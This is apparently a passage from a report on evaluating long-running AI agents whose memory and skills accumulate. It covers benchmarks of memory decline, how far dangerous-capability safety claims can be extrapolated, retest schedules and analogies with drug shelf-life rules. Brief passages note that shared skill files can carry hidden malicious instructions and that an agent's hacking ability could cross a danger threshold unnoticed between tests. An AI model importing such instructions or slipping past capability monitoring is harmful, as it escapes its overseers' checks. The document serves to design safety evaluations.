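An agent's performance can also decline when it has made no mistakes, because the world has changed or because its memory can't hold everything. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures both. It simulates an assistant's work over 50 sessions, in settings such as software planning and managing a household budget. Facts appear in the conversations, some of them later change, and similar facts about other people or projects accumulate. At ten points, the agent answers questions about what it should know.

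The table shows losses for five of the ten memory systems tested, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| How the agent keeps its memory | Facts missing from memory by the end | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, with a search tool (Naive RAG) | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Layered store (MemoryOS) | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
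| Summaries | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Notes that the model repeatedly consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

The systems that kept everything had trouble finding the right version of a fact. If a customer has moved house eight times and a search returns five passages, all five may contain old addresses. In longer simulations of 200 sessions, the simple search tool began to fail once a fact had more versions than one search could return. Consolidated notes usually held the latest value of anything that changed often, but lost almost all the details that never changed.

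The decline was often hard to notice because the agent with the simple search tool rarely said it didn't know, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else. Accuracy was even lower when the agent had to use a fact during a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when it was asked about the fact directly. A customer could receive polished emails for weeks without realising that the agent's memory was failing.

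These tests measure recall of facts about users and projects. Some dangerous work depends on such facts. For example, an intruder has to remember which machines it has already entered. Knowing how to write an exploit depends on them much less, so an agent could get worse at recalling these facts and still be a competent hacker.

### Memory in a mixed stream of work

The tests above were designed to bring out particular failures, so they don't show whether memory helps or hurts in ordinary use. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by giving agents 300 tasks from six existing benchmarks, including software repair, web research and customer service. It combined three models with five methods of learning from experience. The agents kept either a separate memory for each benchmark, one memory across all the benchmarks in sequence, or one memory across all the tasks in random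 order. They never saw the correct answers, so they had to judge what had worked.

| Model | Score without memory | Combinations that beat it | Average gain, separate memories | Average gain, in sequence | Average gain, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | 4 of 15 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | 14 of 15 | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | 13 of 15 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

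The average gain across all the combinations was only about one point, or three tasks out of 300. All 15 results for a model are also compared with the same no-memory score, so if that score was high or low by chance, every comparison would shift. A single noisy benchmark can also distort an average. GPT-5.4's best result was a 4.6-point gain with one method on the shuffled tasks, but nearly all of that came from the customer-service benchmark, where the model's score varied widely between repeats.

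Mixing different kinds of work hurt at least one method. ACE, which writes lessons into the agent's instructions, raised Opus 4.7's score to 67.0 with separate memories but lowered it to 61.9 on the shuffled tasks. Most of that loss came from the customer-service tasks, where the score fell from 93.3 to 72.0, while software repair hardly changed. Methods that looked up only the relevant notes handled the mixture better. A developer who tested ACE on one kind of work would therefore expect growth, even though a customer with varied work might see a loss.

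Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 gained little because it failed too many tasks to collect useful experience. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more than the stronger Opus 4.7. The scores are averages over each whole stream, so they also can't show whether an agent was improving or declining by the end.

### Agents that ran for weeks

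The best-known agents that have operated for weeks or months don't provide a usable growth curve either. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's income depended on demand, prices and the agent's ability, and Anthropic published no series of scores on held-out tasks. The business did better in a later phase, but by then Anthropic had switched to newer models and provided better tools, so the improvement can't be credited to accumulated experience.

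The AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, has run groups of agents on shared goals since April 2025. The organisers keep setting new goals and adding new models, so a chart of its results over time would mostly reflect those changes.

Long game runs are useful because the goal stays fixed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took roughly 800 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, but the independent developer running it modified the surrounding software during the run. A second run with finalized software took about half as long. Even when nothing changes, an agent can reach a later town in a game without having become more capable.

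These projects are useful for discovering how agents fail outside a laboratory. To get a growth curve from one, a developer would need to keep the model and software fixed, save a copy of the agent's files every week, and score each copy on the same held-out tasks. Keeping the model fixed would be inconvenient in a commercial product because customers generally want the newest one.

### Changes from outside

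Replacing the model can help or harm an agent's memory, depending on how the memory works. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the memory at session 30 and compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept the original model. When GPT-6 Luna replaced the much older GPT-4o-mini in a system with self-managed notes, the share of stored facts lost by the end was 21 percentage points lower. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in a system with consolidated notes, the share lost was 64 points higher, because the newer model condensed the notes far more aggressively. The replacement had little effect on memory systems that kept the original text and searched it.

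Replacing the model helps most with the work the model itself does. GPT-6 Luna was no better than GPT-4o-mini at avoiding confusion between similar facts when both relied on the same simple search tool, because a better model can't use a passage that the search never returns. A new search tool could fix that without changing the model.

The software that runs the agent can have an equally large effect. In Han and colleagues' main comparison, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 opened the right skill on 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 71% in Codex. GPT-5.5 found the right skill almost every time in both programs but followed the skill's instructions less closely in Codex.

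Agents can also gain skills from other agents. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes systems in which many users' agents contribute to a shared library. An agent connected to such a library could gain a skill overnight that a stranger's agent had learned. The survey also describes skill files as a possible route for hidden malicious instructions, so importing a useful skill could also introduce dangerous behaviour.

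People can also improve an agent by deleting records from its memory. When Xiong and colleagues combined the strict check with regular deletion, the hospital agent's memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248, and its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%. An administrator who deletes old records to save space could therefore make the agent more capable without intending to.

### Why decline is weak evidence of lasting inability

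Suppose an agent's score on hacking tasks rises to 45 in month two and falls to 30 by month four, and the danger threshold is 50. The score could rise again if the cause of the decline goes away, and several of the causes above are easy to remove. The developer would therefore need to show that the cause will last before arguing that the agent has passed its peak and will stay below the threshold.

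Zhu and colleagues used a method that helps separate lost knowledge from knowledge the agent merely fails to find. They asked the same questions under three conditions. The agent first used its memory normally. Next, the software handed it the relevant items from its own store, as a perfect search tool would. Finally, the software gave it the relevant passages from the original history. If $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the accuracies under these conditions, the errors divide up as follows:

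$$\underbrace{A_2-A_1}_{\text{search}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_3-A_2}_{\text{storage}} \;+\; \underbrace{1-A_3}_{\text{use}} \;=\; 1-A_1$$

Suppose an agent answers 40% of the questions correctly in normal use, 80% with perfect search and 90% with the original history. Its low score comes mainly from the search tool, and a customer could quickly recover up to 40 points by installing a better one. Another 10 points are lost because the agent's store lacks information that was in the original history, and anyone who kept that history could recover them. The last 10 points are for questions the model gets wrong even with the original history, and a stronger model might answer some of those. Zhu and colleagues caution that the gaps suggest the likely source of a problem and aren't an exact breakdown of causes.

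A developer could run the same comparison on dangerous tasks by giving the agent its most relevant skills and notes. If the score stayed low, that would be better evidence of inability than a falling curve, but only for that model and that store of skills and notes. A customer can copy all the written skills to a stronger model, which may succeed with procedures that the first model kept getting wrong.

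Some losses are harder to undo. If an agent has overwritten the only copy of a detailed procedure with a vague summary, no search tool can recover it. But the agent could relearn the procedure, probably faster with a newer model, and many companies keep backups. A decline in the average score is also weak evidence that any particular skill has declined, since an agent that has forgotten its customers' addresses may still have a working exploit in its files.

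## How far past the longest run can a claim be defended?

The most likely curve is enough for estimating how useful an agent will be at month six, but a safety claim requires an upper limit on the agent's capability that holds until the deployment ends.

If missing a dangerous agent would do 1,000 times as much damage as running an unnecessary test, another test is worth running whenever the chance that it would catch a dangerous agent is above 0.1%. A developer who gives fast growth a 5% chance can reasonably leave it out of a sales forecast but has to plan for it in a safety claim.

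### Two curves and a threshold of 60

Curves A and B, the two log-sigmoids that nearly coincide for the first 12 hours, show how much this matters. If the danger threshold is 60, curve A never reaches it, because 60 is its ceiling, but curve B crosses it after about 81 hours. The table shows what each curve predicts for claims of different lengths, all based on a 12-hour run.

| End of the claim | Extrapolation ratio | Curve A | Curve B | Gap |
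|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 24 | 2 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 2.2 |
| Hour 36 | 3 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 4.0 |
| Hour 72 | 6 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Hour 144 | 12 | 53.7 | 65.8 | 12.1 |
| Six months | 365 | 59.1 | 89.4 | 30.3 |

A developer could defend a claim up to hour 36, since both curves are still more than eight points below the threshold. At hour 72, curve B is only 1.3 points below it, which is less than the ordinary scatter of scores. A claim that ends at hour 144 is true only if curve B is wrong, and the 12-hour data provide almost no evidence that it is. Other curves that fit the data may rise faster than B, so the real limit could be earlier.

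Curve A doesn't support a six-month claim either. It stays below 60, but the gap keeps shrinking. Even if a developer knew the curve exactly, the 95% upper limit for a single score would pass 60 after about 460 hours, or 19 days, assuming scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 2 points.

### One long run or many short ones

The best way to tell the curves apart is to run the agent for longer. Within the first 12 hours, the gap between them is widest at hour 4, when it is 1.1 points. At hour 72 it is 7.7 points, almost seven times as wide. Averaging reduces random error only by the square root of the number of scores, so it takes about 48 scores at hour 4, each from a separate run, to separate the curves as well as one score at hour 72. If each of those runs lasted 12 hours, together they would use 576 agent hours, eight times as many as the single long run.

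Using every hourly score makes the difference larger. If the errors are independent and every run follows the same curve, one 72-hour run distinguishes A from B as well as about 220 runs of 12 hours. If each run can have its own height and its own slope in log time, only the bend in the scores distinguishes A from B, and the 72-hour run does this as well as about 50 of the 12-hour runs.

A single long run shows only how one agent behaved, and deployments differ, so it makes sense to use a fixed budget for several long runs. *EdgeBench* ran three 12-hour trials per task and model, about 24,000 agent hours in total, which would be enough for 335 runs of 72 hours. ByteDance Seed needed the short trials to cover 134 tasks, but a developer making a claim about one dangerous capability needs fewer kinds of task and more hours on each.

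### How drug makers set expiry dates

A drug company may want to sell a pill with a two-year expiry date after testing it for one year. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical standards for drug regulators, and its *Evaluation of Stability Data* describes when a proposed shelf life may go beyond the period that long-term tests cover. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) reports that ICH adopted a new version of its stability guideline on 26 November 2026, with several changes from an April 2025 draft. The limits below are for synthetic drugs and come from the draft, which is on the website of the US drug regulator, the FDA. Each multiple is the longest total shelf life relative to the tested period, and each number of months is the most a company can add to that period.

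| Evidence | Stored at room temperature | Refrigerated |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no change or variability | 2×, up to 12 months | 1.5×, up to 6 months |
| Some change or variability, with a supporting statistical analysis | 2×, up to 12 months | 1.5×, up to 6 months |
| Some change or variability, with no statistical analysis | 1.5×, up to 6 months | up to 3 months |
| Significant change in hot storage but not in milder "intermediate" storage, with a statistical analysis | 1.5×, up to 6 months | generally none |
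| Significant change in both | generally none | generally none |

Companies normally test at least three batches. If the batches behave too differently to combine, the shortest-lived one sets the limit. Companies also have to keep testing after approval to confirm the extrapolated date. The draft allows extrapolation past its usual limits with more advanced modelling.

If the most generous rule were applied to agents, a 72-hour run would support a claim about six days of operation, and a claim about six months would require a three-month run.

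The multiple doesn't carry over to agents because it depends on chemistry. Many chemical attributes of a synthetic drug change at a roughly constant rate in storage, so a straight line is a reasonable forecast. ICH generally doesn't assume this for biological products such as vaccines and antibodies, and its draft excludes them from the rules in the table. For a well-characterised biological substance stored frozen, it allows up to 1.5 times the tested period and at most 12 months more, provided no meaningful change appears in the data. Agents are more like biological products than synthetic drugs in this respect. They also pose a problem that neither kind of drug does, because they can be given new resources, such as a database, partway through a deployment.

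The statistical test for a drug's shelf life is also too lenient for an agent. A drug company can set the shelf life at the point where the 95% confidence limit for the average reaches the acceptable limit. A safety claim about one customer's agent needs the wider prediction interval, which also accounts for how much individual agents vary around the average.

The structure of the rules is more useful than the numbers. The rules set both a relative and an absolute limit on extrapolation, allow less of it when the evidence is weaker, go by the worst batch, and require real data to eventually replace the forecast. The draft's reason is that, for the period beyond the data, "No such internal check is possible". A developer can check a curve against the scores it was fitted to, but has nothing to check it against beyond them.

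### Survival curves and accelerated tests

Health economists often extrapolate much further than drug chemists. A cancer trial may follow patients for two years, but the drug's value depends on how much it lengthens their lives in total. Under the technical guidance for NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, analysts should fit several standard formulas and justify the long-term part of the chosen curve with outside evidence, such as patient registries and expert opinion.

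Agent developers could easily copy the practice of showing several curves, but outside evidence is harder to get. A health economist can look up how earlier patients with the same disease fared after ten years, and knows that patients rarely die at a lower rate than healthy people of the same age. There is no comparable record of agents that ran for six months with fixed models and regular held-out scores. A benchmark's maximum of 100 limits the curve, but it doesn't help predict whether the curve will cross a threshold of 60.

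Engineers and drug makers also speed up ageing. Storing a pill at 40°C instead of 25°C makes it degrade faster, and the Arrhenius equation gives the rate:

$$k = A\,e^{-E_a/(RT)}$$

Here $k$ is the speed of the reaction, $T$ is the absolute temperature, $R$ is the gas constant, $A$ is a constant for the reaction, and $E_a$ is its activation energy, the energy barrier molecules must overcome to react. The extra 15 degrees makes a reaction about 2.6 times as fast if $E_a$ is 50 kilojoules per mole, 5 times as fast at 83, and 10 times as fast at 120. Six months of hot storage is therefore equivalent to about 16 months, two and a half years or five years at the lower temperature, and we can't tell which without knowing the activation energy. A different reaction may also dominate at high temperature, which would make the equation's answer wrong even with the right constants.

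Developers could accelerate an agent's experience by giving it a month's tasks in a day. To test whether this works, they could run matched agents at two speeds and plot the capability of each against the number of tasks completed. If the curves coincide, the number of tasks is a good measure of experience, at least over that range. The fast test would still miss changes that depend on elapsed time, such as a customer connecting new software or a colleague's agent sharing its skills.

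### What current safety rules require

Safety-case papers raise the problem but don't set a limit. Clymer and colleagues leave the developer to decide how long the deployment window is and how large a margin is comfortable.

Developers' frameworks also contain provisions that could apply. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, hosts the text of one such framework from November 2025 on its website. The framework defines trigger points for light and full evaluations during both development and deployment, and includes "appropriate safety margins". These provisions protect against growth in an agent's memory only if the trigger points include something other than a new model version.

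The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail. Developers of the most advanced models can follow it voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the part of the code in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has to:

- run lighter tests at trigger points, which it can define by time, computing power, user access or the tools a model can use, among other things
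- include a safety margin that takes account of possible "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and of how accurate similar assessments have been
- state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold
- update its report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities or uses change materially
- update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions

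None of the chapter's ten commitments limits how far a developer may extrapolate. A developer that tested an agent for 72 hours and updated its report after six months of continuous use would meet the reporting deadline, even though the agent had by then run 61 times as long as it did in the test. The developer would still have to include a margin, but the chapter gives no method for calculating one.

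Under one of the exceptions, a developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities haven't changed since the last report. This is a particular problem for agents that accumulate skills. A developer who has frozen the weights could easily assume that capabilities haven't changed, but finding out requires testing the model with the memory it has built up. The chapter's examples of material changes are further training, additional tools and more computation during use, but not accumulated memory, although its list of possible risk sources does include the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks".

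Another provision is a good reason to test that memory. An appendix to the code requires developers to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match its expected use, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). If customers will use an agent for months with its notes intact, a test that starts with an empty memory doesn't match that use.

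### Claims with an expiry date

A developer can give the claim an expiry date based on the length of the longest run, as drug makers do with their products. At expiry, the agent has to pass a new test, return to an earlier state or stop. The claim's reliability depends on the developer enforcing this requirement. If customers depend on the agent by then, the developer will be under pressure to renew the claim with whatever evidence is available.

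The retests don't need to be very frequent. If each one tests the deployed agent with its accumulated memory, the developer can extrapolate from the latest measured score. The table shows several retest schedules for an agent that works continuously for six months after a 72-hour run.

| Rule | Retests in six months | Longest stretch without one |
|---|---|---|
| Every 72 hours | 59 | 3 days |
| When total hours reach 1.5 times the last tested point | 10 | 58 days |
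| When total hours double | 5 | 87 days |
| When total hours double, or after 30 days, whichever comes first | 8 | 30 days |

Five tests are enough to keep the ratio at or below 2 throughout. The last comes at hour 2,304, and the agent then works for almost three months without another. That gap is reasonable if growth slows with the logarithm of time, but a sharp break could come soon after a test and go unnoticed for weeks. Adding a 30-day limit on the gap between tests, much like ICH's limit in months, requires three more tests and removes most of that risk.

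An agent that works two hours a day accumulates 365 hours in six months. If the doubling rule counts active hours, the agent would need retests at hours 144 and 288. The calendar limit would add a few more retests, which is useful because customers can connect new tools while the agent is idle.

Evaluators should test an agent on a schedule and also after events that can suddenly change its abilities, such as a new model, a new tool, access to a shared skill library, a large deletion from memory or the first appearance of certain kinds of code, such as a network scanner. A rise in scores above the fitted curve should also trigger a test. However, someone has to think of these triggers beforehand, and an agent's abilities may grow through ordinary accumulation without setting one off. Triggers therefore work better as an addition to a schedule than as a replacement for it.

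### Keeping test agents ahead of customers

The developer could also start several test agents before the product launches and keep them running, so that no customer's agent ever has more experience than the test agents. American airworthiness rules set a similar limit for airliners. Until an airliner type's full-scale fatigue test is complete, no aircraft of that type may fly more than half as many cycles as the test airframe has been through.

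Test agents can easily stay ahead of customers who use an agent lightly. A test agent that works around the clock gets through six months of two-hour days in about 15 days. Staying ahead of a customer who also runs the agent continuously is much harder. If the test agents start three days earlier, they reach every point three days before that customer does, so the developer has three days to notice a dangerous change and act on it. To get a longer warning, the developer has to either launch later or find a valid way to accelerate the test.

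Ten test agents running continuously for six months would use 43,800 agent hours, somewhat more than all the agents in *EdgeBench* combined. That would be expensive for a research group, but a company with thousands of customers could probably afford it easily. It is harder to make the test agents' work representative, because their skills will reflect the tasks the developer gave them, and a customer with unusual work may end up with a very different skill library. Giving the test agents varied jobs in random order would cover more of the range of customers' work but could never cover all of it.

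### Testing the deployed agent's own memory

A warm-start test on a real deployment avoids the need to imitate the customer. It could work like this:

1. Copy the agent's notes, tools and skill library, and remove passwords and other credentials.
2. Load the copy into an isolated environment with the same model and software.
3. Give the agent dangerous test tasks that it has never seen, each in a fresh context.
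4. Repeat the tests with the most relevant skills placed directly in front of the agent, in case it fails to find them.
5. Delete the copy, so that neither the tasks nor the results enter the real agent's memory.

The chess experiments by Singh and colleagues followed much the same pattern, and they show that frequent testing can take more games than learning does. In the harder chess setting, each checkpoint had 16 games for learning and 24 for testing.

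Even that was a small sample for each level of difficulty. If an agent fails all of 12 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, using a 95% upper limit. After 60 straight failures the limit falls to about 5%, which is still far too high for some capabilities, since an attacker can keep trying.

By the same arithmetic, if a developer tests 60 randomly chosen customer deployments and finds none dangerous, up to about 5% of all deployments could still be dangerous. Lowering that upper limit below 0.1% would take around 3,000 tests that find no dangerous deployments. A developer could first test the deployments with the largest libraries or the most security-related work, but library size was a poor guide to progress in NetHack.

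Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. An agent's memory may hold a company's contracts and its employees' messages, and many customers won't let the developer copy them. The test could run on the customer's own computers and send back only the scores, but the developer would then have to distribute dangerous test tasks, which would make the tasks more likely to leak.

### Starting with an expert's library

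A developer can have specialists write good skills and give them to the agent on the first day, instead of waiting for the agent to build its own. If the agent still fails the dangerous tasks by a wide margin, that is fairly good evidence that a few weeks of its own note-taking won't be enough to pass them. The test takes days instead of months, and it also covers the case where a customer installs a skill library from someone else.

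Human-written skills are a strong test in some fields. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, they helped GPT-6 Luna with cybersecurity far more than the skills it had revised itself, but the self-revised skills did better overall. An expert's library therefore shows what the agent can do with one good set of skills, but it can't serve as an upper limit because the agent may later find methods that the experts missed.

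A developer could improve the test by combining human skills with the best ones from long accumulation runs into one library and letting the agent revise it over several rounds. The finished library would contain working attack methods, so it would need the same protection as the model's weights.

### Checking the forecast and setting the margin

Before relying on a curve, a developer can hide the later scores from the person or program that fits it, then check the forecast against them. The test has to extrapolate by the same ratio as the claim. To test a claim about deployments twice as long as a 72-hour run, the developer would fit the curve to the first 36 hours. Six months is about 61 times as long as that run, so a test of a six-month claim could fit only the first 71 minutes.

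Seventy-one minutes of scores is too little data to fit a useful curve. If a fit needs at least six hours of data, a 72-hour run can check ratios of up to 12, and a six-month claim at that ratio needs a run of 365 hours, or about 15 days. The successful forecast in *EdgeBench* had a ratio of only 1.8, and Singh and colleagues never projected beyond a ratio of 3.

A good result on withheld data shows that the formula could extrapolate across that stretch of that run, but the trend could still change later. The test is valid only if the developer chooses the formula before seeing the withheld scores.

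Past errors are a better basis for a margin than a round number. A developer could keep a record of all its forecasts, sorted by ratio, and set the margin for a new claim above the largest errors recorded at that claim's ratio. The EU code's reference to the historical accuracy of similar assessments lends some support to this approach. The record would soon contain many forecasts at ratios of 2 or 3, but hardly any at 60.

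For the two constructed curves, covering the gap between them at a ratio of 2 requires a margin of just over 2 points, plus an allowance for scatter and for differences between deployments. At six months, the gap requires a margin of 30 points. With a threshold of 60, the forecast would then have to stay below 30 for the whole deployment. Both curves pass 30 within five hours, so a margin wide enough for a six-month claim would have ruled the agent out by then.

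### Limiting what the agent keeps

The ratio stays low if the agent can't accumulate much. A developer could reset the agent's memory to a tested copy every 72 hours, so the agent would never have more than 72 hours of experience beyond that copy. If the copy came from the end of a 72-hour run, a 144-hour test would cover everything that follows, as long as nothing else changes. A read-only skill library has a similar effect, although an agent can still learn within a single long task.

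Customers would lose much of what they wanted from a persistent agent, though a partial limit might preserve more of it. The agent could keep facts about people and projects but need approval to save programs, since programs produced most of the improvement in the best chess agents. This would probably slow the growth of hacking skills more than it slowed ordinary office work, but nobody has measured the difference. An agent can also learn almost as much from a written procedure as from a script.

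Resetting an agent's memory can also fail to remove everything it has gained. An agent that works on a company's software can leave useful code in the company's files, which the reset won't delete, and other agents may hold copies of its skills. Pruning can even make an agent better, as it did for the hospital agent that improved after most of its records were removed. A developer who uses these limits therefore still needs to test the limited agent, including its access to whatever it has left elsewhere.

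### The case for curves with margins

Every deployment outlasts its tests in some respect, so developers can't really avoid extrapolating. A developer who releases an agent after a day-one test and publishes no curve is assuming that the agent's capabilities won't grow at all, which is usually a worse forecast than a fitted curve.

Good evidence from the 12-hour runs and from reinforcement learning supports extrapolating curves over short distances. Growth in the 12-hour runs also slowed over time, so a doubling of experience is a fairly small step, and a margin of several points is practical at that distance. Publishing the curve also makes it possible to see when it is wrong. If the next scores are above it, the developer knows within days that something has changed, whereas a judgement that the agent is "well below" the threshold provides no number to compare those scores with.

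Testing every new model for three months would delay many of them until stronger models had replaced them. If developers won't run a test that long, an extrapolated curve with a margin and a retest date may protect better than requiring the test.

### The case against

The objection is that the margin comes from the same data as the curve, and those data contain almost no information about the events that would invalidate the claim. A margin based on scatter in the data accounts for that scatter, but not for a sharp break in month two, a skill that makes several others useful, or a better model reading the same notes. After a clean 72-hour run, the developer's estimate of how likely such events are still depends mostly on what they believed beforehand, so the margin expresses that belief as a number of points. A margin on an average score also gives little protection against an agent that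 learns one dangerous kind of break-in.

The company that chooses the formula and the clock also earns money from a longer claim. The company needn't be dishonest to prefer the formula that levels off. An outside reviewer could insist on several curves and the least favourable reasonable clock, but would have no data to prove the company wrong.

These objections matter much more for long claims than for short ones. If a developer extrapolates from hour 72 to hour 144 and then tests the deployed agent again, a wrong curve goes uncorrected for at most three days. If the developer relies on the same curve until month six, the agent could cross the threshold in the first week and stay above it for the rest of the deployment without anyone knowing.
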